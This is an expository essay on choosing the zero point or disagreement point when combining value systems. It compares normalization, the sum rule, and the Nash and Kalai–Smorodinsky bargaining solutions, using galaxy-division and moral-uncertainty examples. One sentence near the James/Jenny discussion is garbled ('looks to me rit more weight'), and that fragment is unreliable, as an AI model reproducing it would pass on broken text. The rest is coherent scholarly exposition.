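# Choosing the zero point and baseline outcome when comparing value systems

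## What a zero point is and why fixing the scale leaves it open

Rules for compromise between conflicting value systems usually start by putting the systems' valuations on a common scale. Several of the best-known rules also need a baseline, which is the outcome from which they measure each party's gains and losses. The common scale does not supply one. A value system, or view for short, is a complete ranking of outcomes and of lotteries over outcomes. A person or a group may hold one, and a moral theory is one if its ranking is complete. The baseline problem arises whenever something has to be divided between such views, such as a charity budget or the resources of the long-run future.

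Two views, A and B, have to divide 100 galaxies. Each values the galaxies it runs in proportion to their number and is indifferent to the rest. Both accept that one galaxy counts as one unit for either of them, which settles the scale, and both want a division with equal gains. If a breakdown in the talks would leave both with nothing, equal gains means 50 galaxies each. If a breakdown would leave A with 30 galaxies and B with 10, with the other 60 wasted, an agreement adds 60 galaxies, or 30 for each, so A gets 60 and B gets 40. The preferences and the exchange rate are the same in both cases. Adding up utilities doesn't determine the division either, because every complete division adds up to 100.

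Calling 50 each fair still assumes a baseline, because 50 each is an equal gain only for parties who start from nothing. A's side could have had 30 by walking away, so it has grounds to ask why gains are measured from zero.

### Utility from choices among lotteries

A utility function is a set of numbers that represents a view's ranking. The usual way to get the numbers, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, uses choices among lotteries. (For a moral theory, these are the choices of someone who followed it.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The order alone doesn't determine how far apart the three lie. To find that out, we can offer the person either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that yields Cardiff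 or Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1, Bangkok must then get 3/4. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4. The second set of numbers is the first multiplied by 4, plus 1, and it represents the same choices.

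The two reference outcomes need not be the best and the worst. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how to go outside them: if outcomes a and b have utilities 0 and 1, and someone is indifferent between b and an even chance of a or some better outcome c, then c has utility 2. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for any ranking that meets a handful of conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive, for instance, and mixing the same third prize into two lotteries must not reverse their order. They also proved that the resulting function is unique except for two free constants. If u represents a view, so does

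a·u + b, for any a greater than 0 and any b.

Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and 20 Celsius is 68, so whether one temperature is "twice as warm" as another depends on the scale, but whether one rise is twice another does not. The lottery choices settle that the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. They do not settle whether Bangkok has positive utility, or how many times better than Amsterdam it is, because they do not single out an option with zero utility. Such statements need an extra premise to have a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* describe it as an argument that a rational ranking contains some privileged option whose utility is zero.

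The constants a and b can be chosen separately. The constant a sets the unit, and b sets the zero point, which is the outcome or level of value to which the function assigns zero.

### Normalization fixes the unit only

Normalization is a rule that fixes the unit of each view's utility so that views can be combined. Range normalization divides a view's utilities by the distance between its best and its worst option:

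û(x) = u(x) / (max u − min u).

Variance normalization divides them by their standard deviation σ, the square root of the average squared distance from the view's mean utility over the options:

û(x) = u(x) / σ.

The choice between range and variance normalization matters a good deal. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge the methods by the principle that moral theories in which a person has equal confidence should have equal influence on what the person does. They imagine Sophie, who gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on lying and 99% to a utilitarian theory. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible world contains ten billion happy lives and the worst contains ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save Sophie's family. Range normalization makes the lie as bad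 on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%. Variance normalization reduces the stakes of theories like the absolutist one, which sort nearly all options into two groups.

The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that normalising by variance has its own drawback, because listing the same option twice changes the variance but not the range. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that variance is undefined until each option has a weight, and propose using the decision-maker's prior probabilities as the weights.

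This dispute is about the constant a, and settling it would not fix b. Adding 1,000 to every number in one view's utility function raises its best and worst options by the same amount, so the range doesn't change. The mean also rises by 1,000, so every distance from the mean stays the same, and so does the standard deviation. Dividing by the range or the standard deviation therefore converts the extra 1,000 into new units but doesn't remove it. The same is true of any measure of spread, because spread depends only on differences between utilities, and b cancels out of every difference.

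Setting the worst option to 0 is a separate decision from dividing utilities by their range. People who normalize by range often do both in one step, which can make the zero seem to follow from the scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that the shift doesn't change which policy wins when the utilities are added up, so the division is enough for that purpose.

### Three rules for combining views

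The most important rules here are the sum rule, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Party i has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. If there is no agreement, party i gets utility dᵢ. Bargaining theorists call the list of the dᵢ the disagreement point. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off.

The sum rule picks the outcome x with the highest weighted sum of normalized utilities:

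w₁·û₁(x) + w₂·û₂(x) + …

The Nash solution comes from the mathematician John Nash. It picks, among the outcomes that leave no party below its disagreement utility, the one with the highest product of gains:

(u₁(x) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^w₂ × …

With equal weights one can leave the exponents out, as Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did for two people. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution picks the efficient outcome at which each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. For two parties, with mᵢ for the most that party i could get from any agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, the condition is

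(u₁(x) − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂(x) − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂).

Nash derived the product from four requirements. The solution should be efficient, treat parties in symmetrical positions alike, and not depend on the free constants a and b. And if the parties would settle on some bargain from a large set of options, they should still settle on it when other options drop out. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* that a different set of four requirements singles out a different solution. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that they kept the first three and replaced the last with the requirement that a party should not end up worse off if the options expand while the other party's best attainable result stays the same.

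The rules give different answers when utility is not proportional to resources. Suppose view A still values galaxies in proportion to their number, B's utility is the square root of its share, and a breakdown in bargaining leaves both with nothing. Each utility already runs from 0 to 1, so range normalization changes nothing. With equal weights, the sum rule gives B 25 of the 100 galaxies, the Nash solution gives it 33 and a third, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it about 38, the point at which both sides reach 62% of their best result. (Kıbrıs derives the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky figures with the same algebra, for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country.) All three give B less than half. B's square-root utility means that it dislikes gambles, and both bargaining solutions favour the opponent of a risk-averse party.

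The two bargaining solutions use the disagreement point, d, but the sum rule does not. Adding 1,000 to all of A's utilities also raises A's utility at d by 1,000, so A's gains over d don't change, and neither does the result. The number assigned to the baseline is therefore as arbitrary as any other utility number, but someone still has to decide which outcome serves as the baseline.

### Three jobs for one word

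"Zero" can mean the origin from which a rule measures gains, which is the d that the formulas subtract. It can also mean the fallback, since no party will agree to anything worse. Or it can mean the line between good and bad within a single view, where an outcome is no better or worse than nothing.

Standard bargaining theory uses one point for the first two jobs, with good reason in ordinary negotiations. In the model Kıbrıs sets out, an agreement needs everyone's consent, and any bargainer can bring about the disagreement outcome by refusing. Nobody will therefore accept anything worse than that outcome, so it is natural to measure gains from there. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) list the two effects separately. An agreement is a candidate only if it leaves no party worse off than disagreement would, and a party with little to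 gain from agreement bargains from a stronger position. The second effect would remain even if the first were dropped.

A person's choices over lotteries don't reveal where the line between good and bad falls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who make identical choices over every lottery, although the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. For the second person, every option falls below the line.

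An extension of the galaxy case shows how the three can differ. Suppose that A runs 20 galaxies today and B runs 50, with 30 unclaimed. If the talks fail, A and B will fight, which will leave A with 30 galaxies and B with 10 and ruin the rest. Under both views, running no galaxies is neutral. An offer of 25 galaxies for A and 75 for B would give A more than it has today and be better than neutral by A's own standards. But A's negotiators will turn it down, because the fight would bring them 30.

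An arbitrator who wants equal gains can measure them from any of the three zero points. Measuring from today's holdings leaves 30 galaxies to add and gives a division of 35 to 65. Measuring from the result of the fight gives 60 to 40, and measuring from the neutral level gives 50 to 50. All three divisions give both parties more than their fallbacks, so using the fallback only as a floor does not rule any of them out. Showing where one zero lies (for example, that A's side would refuse anything under 30) does not by itself show where either of the others should go.

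### Where the question arises

The oldest setting is bargaining between people, where the disagreement point is usually a matter of fact. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. If they fail to agree, each goes home with what he brought, worth 12 units of utility to Bill and 6 to Jack. Nash sets that result to zero and finds the trade with the largest product of gains. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. In real cases, a union and an employer may each misjudge how a strike would turn out, but there is still a fact about how it would turn out.

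Moral uncertainty is a harder case. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true still has to act, and the most popular proposal is to maximize expected choice-worthiness, which is the sum rule with the person's credences as weights. This requires a common unit across theories, and many philosophers doubt that there is one. Following the single most probable theory requires no common unit, but the verdict can change when one splits a theory into two near-identical versions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt instead treat the theories as if they were parties to a negotiation and apply the Nash solution, with the credence in each theory as the exponent on its gain. This needs no common unit, since rescaling one theory's utilities does not change the solution. Splitting a theory does not change it either, because a gain raised to the power 0.2 times the same gain raised to the power 0.3 is that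 gain raised to the power 0.5.

The approach has an appealing result. Suppose James is torn between a theory that favours spending on poverty and one that favours spending on animal welfare, and that each theory values the money spent on its favoured cause in straight proportion. The sum rule then sends the whole budget to one cause, except in a tie. The Nash solution, if one takes the worst available result for each theory as the disagreement point, splits the budget in proportion to James's credences. The reason is that maximizing the product amounts to maximizing

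p₁·log(u₁ − d₁) + p₂·log(u₂ − d₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the credences and u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities, and the logarithm penalizes leaving either theory with very little.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt still end up preferring, tentatively, a version of expected choice-worthiness. Since only expected utilities enter the formula, the Nash solution rates a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole budget exactly as highly as the split, and they doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy to toss the coin. They also find that the verdict depends on how one carves up decisions. Jenny, equally unsure between two theories, faces two choices, and on each choice a different theory sees much more at stake. Taken one at a time, each choice goes to a coin toss. Taken together, they yield a compromise in which each theory prevails on the choice it counts as more important. The second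 objection looks to me

rit more weight than the first, because nobody can take all of life's decisions in one go and any smaller grouping is arbitrary.

The disagreement point is also hard to choose. Theories do not literally negotiate, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They also recognize no privileged zero in any theory's utility function. They propose choosing whichever disagreement point makes the resulting account of moral uncertainty satisfactory. Their candidates include the worst results for each theory, a lottery over the theories' favourite options, and doing nothing. One therefore has to judge the baseline partly by the verdicts it leads to, whereas a mediator in a wage dispute finds out what a strike would cost before applying a rule.

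Compromise over the long-run future can be of either kind. If actual governments or movements negotiate over who may settle which galaxies, a breakdown will have consequences, though nobody can forecast them well. But the aim may instead be to work out a fair division among views, including views with few adherents and no power. Then there are no actual negotiations to break down, and there may be no fact about what each view would have had without an agreement. "What A would have otherwise" could mean what A's present adherents would manage to seize, what they would do with an equal share, or what the future would hold if nobody had raised the matter. In the galaxy case, differences of that kind moved A's share from 35 to 60.

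## When the choice of zero changes the result and when it does not

Moving the baseline in the galaxy case changed the division because the arbitrator wanted equal gains. The sum rule doesn't measure gains, and a short proof shows that the zero points of the views' utility functions don't affect its choice.

### Why constants drop out of a sum

Let W(x) be option x's weighted sum of normalized utilities, with wᵢ as the weight of view i.

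Now add a constant to each view's utilities: c₁ for view 1, c₂ for view 2 and so on. The new total is

W(x) + (w₁·c₁ + w₂·c₂ + …).

The bracketed term does not depend on x, so every option's total changes by the same amount. The option with the highest total stays highest, by the same margin. The same is true of lotteries, because adding c to the utility of every outcome adds c to each lottery's expected utility.

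The proof assumes that the options, the weights and the units stay fixed while the constants change. It also assumes that the rule counts every view under every option. Otherwise a view's constant would count toward some options' totals but not others.

Economists routinely rely on this result. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) constructs utility functions for a social planner that are unique except for each person's additive constant, and sets the constants aside in a footnote because they don't affect the planner's ranking. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a paper on traffic control, applies the same reasoning to a reference level. A planner who maximizes the weighted sum of people's savings relative to a reference cost also minimizes the weighted sum of their costs, whatever the reference is. The Nash ranking in the same paper, however, depends on the reference.

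Suppose two commuters travel for 30 and 35 minutes under one traffic plan, and for 40 and 22 minutes under a second. The second plan saves 3 minutes more in total, whatever reference times we measure savings from. If we multiply the two commuters' savings instead, the second plan scores higher with references of 60 and 40 minutes (20 × 18 = 360, against 30 × 5 = 150), but the first scores higher with references of 45 and 60 minutes (15 × 25 = 375, against 5 × 38 = 190).

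So people who add up utilities have no reason to argue about the zero points themselves. A baseline can still affect their result if they use it to set the unit or if they reject any outcome that leaves someone below it. It also affects any rule that, like the Nash solution, uses gains over the baseline.

### A unit measured from the baseline

Suppose two equally weighted views evaluate three options, P, Q and R. Their utilities are 10, 6 and 0 for view A, and 0, 7 and 10 for view B. Both views have a range of 10, so range normalization divides all the utilities by 10, and Q wins. If the unit is instead "best minus baseline", with a baseline of 5 for A and 0 for B, B's unit is still 10 but A's falls to 5, and P wins narrowly.

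| Option | A | B | Total with range as the unit | Total with "best minus baseline" as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Q | 6 | 7 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| R | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

This is consistent with the proof. If we also subtract the baseline from A's utilities, the last column becomes 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0, with the same order and margins. The division changed the winner. With B's baseline at 0, P overtakes Q once A's baseline exceeds about 4.3.

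Such a unit is attractive because it avoids any direct comparison between people's utilities. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, sets each bargainer's utility to 0 at the status quo and to 1 at the best result that bargainer could get from an acceptable deal, then adds the utilities. He says openly that this amounts to legislating that everyone's status quo is morally equivalent, and likewise everyone's best result. In the example, A's good fallback leaves A only 5 points to gain, so each point counts for twice as much and A's influence doubles. This may fairly represent A's bargaining strength, but it is harder to defend as a measure of how much is at stake for A, because having a fallback doesn't make A's preference for P over Q any stronger.

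The result also depends on how "best" is defined, even when the baseline and the rule of adding up stay the same. Pivato takes the best among outcomes that leave nobody below the status quo, as do Peitler and Schlag (2024) in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. This excludes R, which gives A less than 5, so B's best result becomes 7 and Q beats P by 1.2 to 1.0. (If lotteries among the three options are available, B's best result is 7.5 and Q still wins, by a smaller margin.) Peitler and Schlag mention that earlier versions of the rule, by Cao and by Baris, take each party's best result over all options. P then wins again, by 1.0 to 0.9.

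### Gains over the baseline

For the Nash solution the baseline's effect is easy to calculate when both views are linear, meaning that each values its galaxies in proportion to their number. Let A and B fall back on dA and dB galaxies if they don't agree, with some of the 100 left over. An agreement then adds s = 100 − dA − dB galaxies. If A's gain is g, B's gain is s − g, and with equal weights the Nash solution maximizes

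g·(s − g) = s²/4 − (g − s/2)².

The squared term on the right can only reduce the product, and it vanishes at g = s/2. So each side gains half of what the agreement adds, and A's share is

dA + (100 − dA − dB)/2 = (100 + dA − dB)/2.

A baseline of (0, 0) gives a 50–50 split, while a baseline of (10, 60) gives 25–75, because an agreement adds 30 galaxies and each side gets 15 of them. Each extra galaxy in one side's fallback raises that side's settlement by half a galaxy. Only the difference between the fallbacks matters, so overestimating both by 10 galaxies doesn't change the settlement.

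With unequal weights, A gets dA + wA·(100 − dA − dB), where wA is A's weight and dA and dB are the baseline amounts for A and B. The weights therefore affect only how the galaxies added by the agreement are divided. If A has nine tenths of the weight, it gets 90 galaxies from a baseline of (0, 0) but only 37 from a baseline of (10, 60). The choice of baseline may therefore deserve more attention than the choice of weights.

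The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution matches the equal-weight figures. From the baseline (10, 60), A could get at most 40 galaxies without pushing B below 60, and B could get at most 90 without pushing A below 10, so each side could gain at most 30. The solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain, so both gain 15 and the split is again 25–75. The match holds for any baseline, because both largest gains equal 100 − dA − dB.

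This agreement depends on counting only the deals that leave nobody below the baseline. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) instead defines each party's ideal as its best result among all feasible ones, including those that leave the other party below the baseline. That ideal is 100 galaxies for either side, so A's largest gain becomes 90 and B's becomes 40. If each side receives the same fraction of its largest gain, A ends up with about 30.8 galaxies and B with about 69.2.

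Changing the unit still makes no difference to either solution. Multiplying all of A's utilities by 1,000 multiplies the Nash product of every division by 1,000, and the factor cancels in the Kalai–Smorodinsky condition.

The two solutions coincide here because both views are linear, so the possible deals form a triangle on a graph of the two utilities. Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* considers every solution that leaves no mutual gain unused, treats parties in symmetrical positions alike and ignores changes of unit and zero. On such a triangle, all of these solutions give each party at least half of its largest possible gain. Rescaling makes the parties' positions in the triangle mirror images, so a symmetrical rule has to choose the midpoint. For linear views, then, the result depends on the baseline and not on which of these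 solutions is used.

The sum rule sent James's whole budget to one cause except in a tie, and it does the same with galaxies. Suppose that, after weighting and normalization, a galaxy adds α to the total if A has it and β if B has it. If A gets x galaxies, the total is

α·x + β·(100 − x) = 100·β + (α − β)·x.

If α is larger than β, A gets all 100 galaxies, because the last galaxy is worth as much to A as the first, so each one moved to A raises the total. If β is larger, B gets them all. If α and β are equal, every division of all 100 galaxies has the same total, and the rule does not favor any of them. Range normalization with equal weights produces this tie, but weights of 51% and 49% would give every galaxy to the side with the larger weight.

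Measuring each view's unit from its baseline to its best result does little to help the sum rule split the galaxies. With the baseline (10, 60) and best results taken over all divisions, A's unit is 90 galaxies and B's is 40. Each galaxy then adds more to the sum if it goes to B, so B gets everything. If best results are taken over the acceptable deals only, both units are 30 galaxies and the sum rule again gives a tie. A definite split between linear views therefore requires something beyond the sum rule, and the bargaining solutions get their split from the baseline.

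The baseline matters less when both views like some option nearly as much as their favourites. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two moral theories, plus all lotteries among them. With the baseline at (0, 0), the Nash solution selects the middle option for any credence in the first theory between 0.3 and 0.7. With equal credences, the second theory's baseline can rise from 0 to 0.4 without changing the Nash solution. Without the middle option, the same rise would increase the second theory's utility from 0.5 to 0.7.

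The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is less stable in this example because it depends on each side's largest possible gain, which changes with the baseline. At a baseline of (0, 0.4), it moves to about (0.52, 0.78). The sum rule picks the middle option at every baseline if the unit is the range.

The result can also depend on whether the parties measure gains over no agreement or sacrifices from an ideal, since Nash's axioms give different results in the two cases, according to *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019). Nalebuff looks for solutions that are the same either way. With each party's utility scaled from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at its largest gain, he finds that these solutions must lie between the sum rule's choice and the point of equal gains. When A had linear utility, B had square-root utility and a breakdown left both with nothing, those limits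 were 25 and about 38 galaxies for B. When both views are linear, the two ways of measuring give the same result, because the midpoint of the triangle requires equal sacrifices as well as equal gains.

### The condition that nobody may lose

A sum rule can pick an outcome that one party likes less than having no deal, even if its unit is fixed in advance. This is Treutlein's main objection to normalizing and adding. He studies cooperation between agents too far apart in the universe ever to interact. If their decision-making is similar enough, each can take its own cooperation as evidence that the others cooperate too. He asks which compromise they should all pursue.

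In his example, two players have two actions each. Player 1 can pursue its own goal or help player 2, which lowers player 1's payoff by one unit and raises player 2's by three. Player 2 can take its best action or one that lowers player 1's payoff by three units and its own by one. If they don't compromise, each does what is best by its own values, and both get 0.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum of normalized utilities |
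|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Player 1 helps | −1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Player 2 switches | −3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Both | −4 | 2 | −0.1 |

To normalize by variance, Treutlein treats the four outcomes as equally likely, subtracts each player's mean (−2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2) and divides by a measure of spread. The subtraction makes no difference, by the proof above. Both players' utilities have the same spread, so the division keeps their exchange rate at one to one. The sum is highest when player 1 helps, and player 1 gets −1 instead of 0.

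Treutlein thinks a compromise has to offer everyone a gain by their own estimate, because a rational agent who expects a loss won't take part. He therefore prefers to pick the outcome directly, with a bargaining solution. He favours Nash's, partly because agents who can't communicate have to guess which solution the others will find, and Nash's is a better guess than most because it follows from a few simple, plausible axioms.

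His objection is to how the weights are chosen, not to weighted sums themselves. He also proves that when agents' contributions to the utilities add together and each agent's possible contributions form a smooth curve, the agents must all maximize the same weighted sum or they will miss an outcome that is better for all of them. Normalization fixes the weights in advance, without reference to how the parties would fare alone, whereas a bargaining solution picks the outcome first, and the weights that would have led to it can then be calculated. For the Nash solution with equal bargaining weights, a party's weight in the sum is 1 divided by its gain over the baseline.

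The example is somewhat peculiar, though. Player 1 can't get more than 0 under any outcome, because player 2 is already doing what player 1 would want. No deal is the only outcome that leaves nobody worse off, so a bargaining rule would result in no deal.

The problem doesn't depend on this feature. With the same options P, Q and R and a baseline of 7 for A and 0 for B, a coin toss between P and Q would give A an expected 8 and B an expected 3.5, so both can gain. Range normalization still picks Q, which gives A 6, below its baseline of 7.

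Treutlein leaves open how often normalization has this effect, and in his opening example it does no harm. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the amount spent on her goal, while Bob's goal has diminishing returns to the amount each of them spends on it. If each spends only on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. With this fallback as the zero point, the Nash solution gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. Range normalization followed by the sum rule, which ignores the fallback, gives them about 11.1 and 3.9. Both do better under either rule than they do alone, because Alice's first few units add far more to Bob's goal than Bob's last few do.

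A defender of the sum rule can reply that the rule was never meant to make everyone better off. Pivato distinguishes bargaining solutions, which must respect a status quo because a bargain needs unanimous consent, from social choice rules, which posit no status quo. Weighing moral theories doesn't require unanimous consent, since the theories aren't parties who could withdraw. It would be odd to let a theory with little credence block a choice that is slightly worse according to that theory and much better according to the others.

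A further reply applies even to parties who can leave. Pivato imagines people who expect to face a long series of bargains in roles they can't predict, such as landlord or tenant, and who must choose one rule now. Each maximizes expected utility by choosing a sum rule. If they also want a rule that is unaffected by rescaling anyone's utility, then, under some assumptions about how the future bargains arise, they choose the sum rule that sets the status quo at 0 and the best acceptable result at 1. Pivato compares only rules under which nobody falls below the status quo in any single bargain. But if utilities are comparable, the same reasoning favours dropping that restriction, since removing it can never lower the highest achievable total. In Treutlein's example, someone with an even chance of being either player expects 1 unit if player 1 helps and 0 if there is no deal.

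Treutlein anticipates part of this. He points out that even agents who commit early, knowing very little, have some beliefs about whether the arrangement will benefit them, and that it has to benefit them by those beliefs. This seems right, but it means that the requirement applies to the decision to join. A party that joins before it knows its role can therefore accept a rule that will leave it worse off in some roles, while a party that already knows it is player 1 has no self-interested reason to join. So the strength of the objection depends on whether the parties can really opt out and on how much they know when they could do so.

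One can also add the condition to a sum rule as a floor, by maximizing the total among the outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline. If the units stay fixed, the floor changes the result only when it rules out the option that would have won. With range normalization, a floor of 5 for A removes R, which was already losing, so Q still wins. A floor of 7 also removes Q and leaves only P, if lotteries aren't available. For two linear views with more weight on B, a floor of (10, 60) gives A exactly its 10 galaxies and B the other 90, so both sides accept but A gains nothing from agreeing.

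### Whether an arbitrator can rank outcomes by gains

The bargaining solutions allow splitting, but this has a drawback. Peitler and Schlag prove that an arbitrator cannot arrive at either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution by ranking all outcomes and lotteries and choosing the top one, if the ranking has to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

Suppose the first party's favourite outcome gives the two parties utilities (1, 0), the second party's favourite gives (0, 1), and both get 0 if there is no agreement. Lotteries between the two outcomes fill in the straight line between them, and both solutions pick its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which a fair coin toss provides. The arbitrator must therefore rank the toss strictly above both parties' favourites. The condition on preferences is that mixing the same third prize into two options must not reverse the preference between them.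 Since the toss is half one favourite and half the other, preferring it to the first party's favourite implies preferring the second party's favourite to the first's. Preferring the toss to the second party's favourite implies the opposite, so no ranking that meets the condition can place the toss above both.

Peitler and Schlag cite versions of this result going back to the 1960s and include the proof for completeness. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had found the same conflict for the Nash solution under moral uncertainty. They don't count it as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to maximizing expected choice-worthiness must violate one of the conditions. In the 2024 published version of their paper, they also no longer lean against bargaining overall, and they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than expected choice-worthiness with a normalized unit.

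Many people's first reaction is that the toss is better because it is fair. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) gives three explanations for this reaction that are compatible with the conditions. First, people may care about the procedure, so that losing a public toss is less bad for them than being passed over. The public toss is then a different outcome with higher utilities, so the reaction should be tested on a toss carried out in secret. Second, a coin is the natural way to break a tie between two equally good options. Third, a toss guards against a biased arbitrator, but the theory assumes that the arbitrator is unbiased. Without these considerations, the case for strictly preferring a secret toss looks weak.

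This works better for an indivisible prize than for galaxies, which an arbitrator can divide. But two linear views are each indifferent between a 50–50 division and a coin toss for all the galaxies, so an arbitrator who is indifferent whenever all the parties are must rank the division and the toss equally. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a toss can't be better than both of its outcomes. To prefer the division to giving either view everything, the arbitrator must therefore violate those conditions or care about something that neither view cares about.

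Peitler and Schlag's impossibility proof, which builds on a theorem John Harsanyi put forward in 1955, also limits how a baseline can affect the result. According to the theorem, if an arbitrator's ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and the arbitrator is indifferent whenever all the parties are, then a weighted sum of the parties' utilities represents that ranking. Adding a constant to a party's utility does not change the ranking this sum gives. A baseline can therefore change how this arbitrator ranks a given set of options only by changing the weights, for instance by helping to set the unit of a party's utility. Its only other possible effect is to remove options from the set.

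In Peitler and Schlag's proposal for bargaining, the baseline affects both which outcomes are considered and how each party's utility is scaled. The arbitrator discards every outcome that someone likes less than disagreement, rescales each party's utility to run from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its best remaining outcome, and picks the outcome with the highest sum. They argue that a fair share depends on what the parties could achieve together, and that options someone would never agree to shouldn't influence it. For public policy they recommend a different rule, which uses no disagreement point and measures each person's range over everything that could happen in the setting, whether or not it is available. They also warn that a planner who can freely choose the context for each problem can justify almost any decision.

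## Baselines computed from the options: worst outcomes, a random winner, equal control

A fixed rule for computing the baseline would keep a planner from picking whichever baseline gives the desired result. Three such rules use only the options, the weights of the views and the views' preferences. The baseline can be each view's worst outcome, a lottery over which view decides, or a proportional division of control. None of these rules requires a forecast of what would happen without an agreement, so they also work when there are no actual negotiations.

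### The worst-outcome point

The worst-outcome point gives each view the lowest utility it could get from the available options. In an earlier version from welfare economics, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura's *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979) imagines a state that is worse for everyone than any of the states being ranked. It then ranks those states by the product of each person's gain over the imagined state. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, who call their version the anti-utopia point, instead find each theory's worst result among the available options separately, so the point need not be a possible outcome. For example, if every galaxy must go to either A or B, the worst result for each is to get none, but no division gives none to both.

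No option can leave a view below this point, so no view gets a veto. A view also gains nothing from having powerful adherents, which suits a division meant to be fair to views that have few. And when there are only two options and two theories that disagree about them, the result is simple. Set each theory's utility to 1 at its favourite and 0 at the other option. A lottery that gives the first theory's favourite a chance of λ is then worth λ to the first theory and 1 − λ to the second. With credences p and 1 − p, the Nash solution maximizes

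λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p),

and the maximum is at λ = p. Each theory gets its way with a probability equal to the credence in it. A theory with 1% credence gets a 1% chance, however much it takes to be at stake.

The depth of the baseline matters a lot, though. Kaneko and Nakamura fix their worst state in advance, so adding an option doesn't move it, but someone has to choose the catastrophe. Suppose that for A the catastrophe is as much worse than owning no galaxies as owning 1,000 would be better, and that for B the figure is 1,100. With equal weights, the formula for two linear views gives A a share of (100 − 1,000 + 1,100)/2, which is all 100 galaxies. B gets nothing because the catastrophe is 10% worse for B than for A. With a deeper catastrophe, an even smaller percentage difference would leave B with nothing. This may be tolerable for people, whose worst fates are much alike. It is harder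 to accept for views that disagree about how bad extinction would be, and some pairs of views have no worst outcome in common, such as one that favors as many people as possible and one that favors none.

### A hopeless grant application

Computing the point from the available options avoids having to choose a catastrophe, but it lets irrelevant options affect the point. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah runs a grant programme and has four applications. Application a1 is for cash transfers to poor communities, and a2 is for leaflets promoting veganism. Application a3 would locally eradicate a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals. Application a4 is for migraine research that would inject rats with one randomly selected chemical after another. Abdullah divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that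 counts only humans.

Suppose the division is equal. Without a4, the worst-outcome point is (10, 0). With a4, it is (−50, 0).

| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory | Product of gains without a4 | Product of gains with a4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 600 |
| a2, vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a3, disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 45 | 585 |
| a4, migraine research | −50 | 0 | – | 0 |

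Abdullah should fund a3 if the migraine researchers don't apply and a1 if they do, and no lottery among the applications does better in either case. No one would fund the migraine application, a4, yet its presence changes the choice from a3 to a1, which the all-species theory ranks lower. This happens because the Nash solution responds to percentage changes in gains. With a4 included, the baseline for the all-species theory drops to −50, so going from a1 to a3 raises that theory's gain only from 60 to 65, or about 8%, while reducing the humans-only theory's gain by 10%. If a4 scored −30 on the all-species theory, a3 would still win. As that score falls from −30 to −40, the solution moves from a3 to a1 through lotteries between the two.

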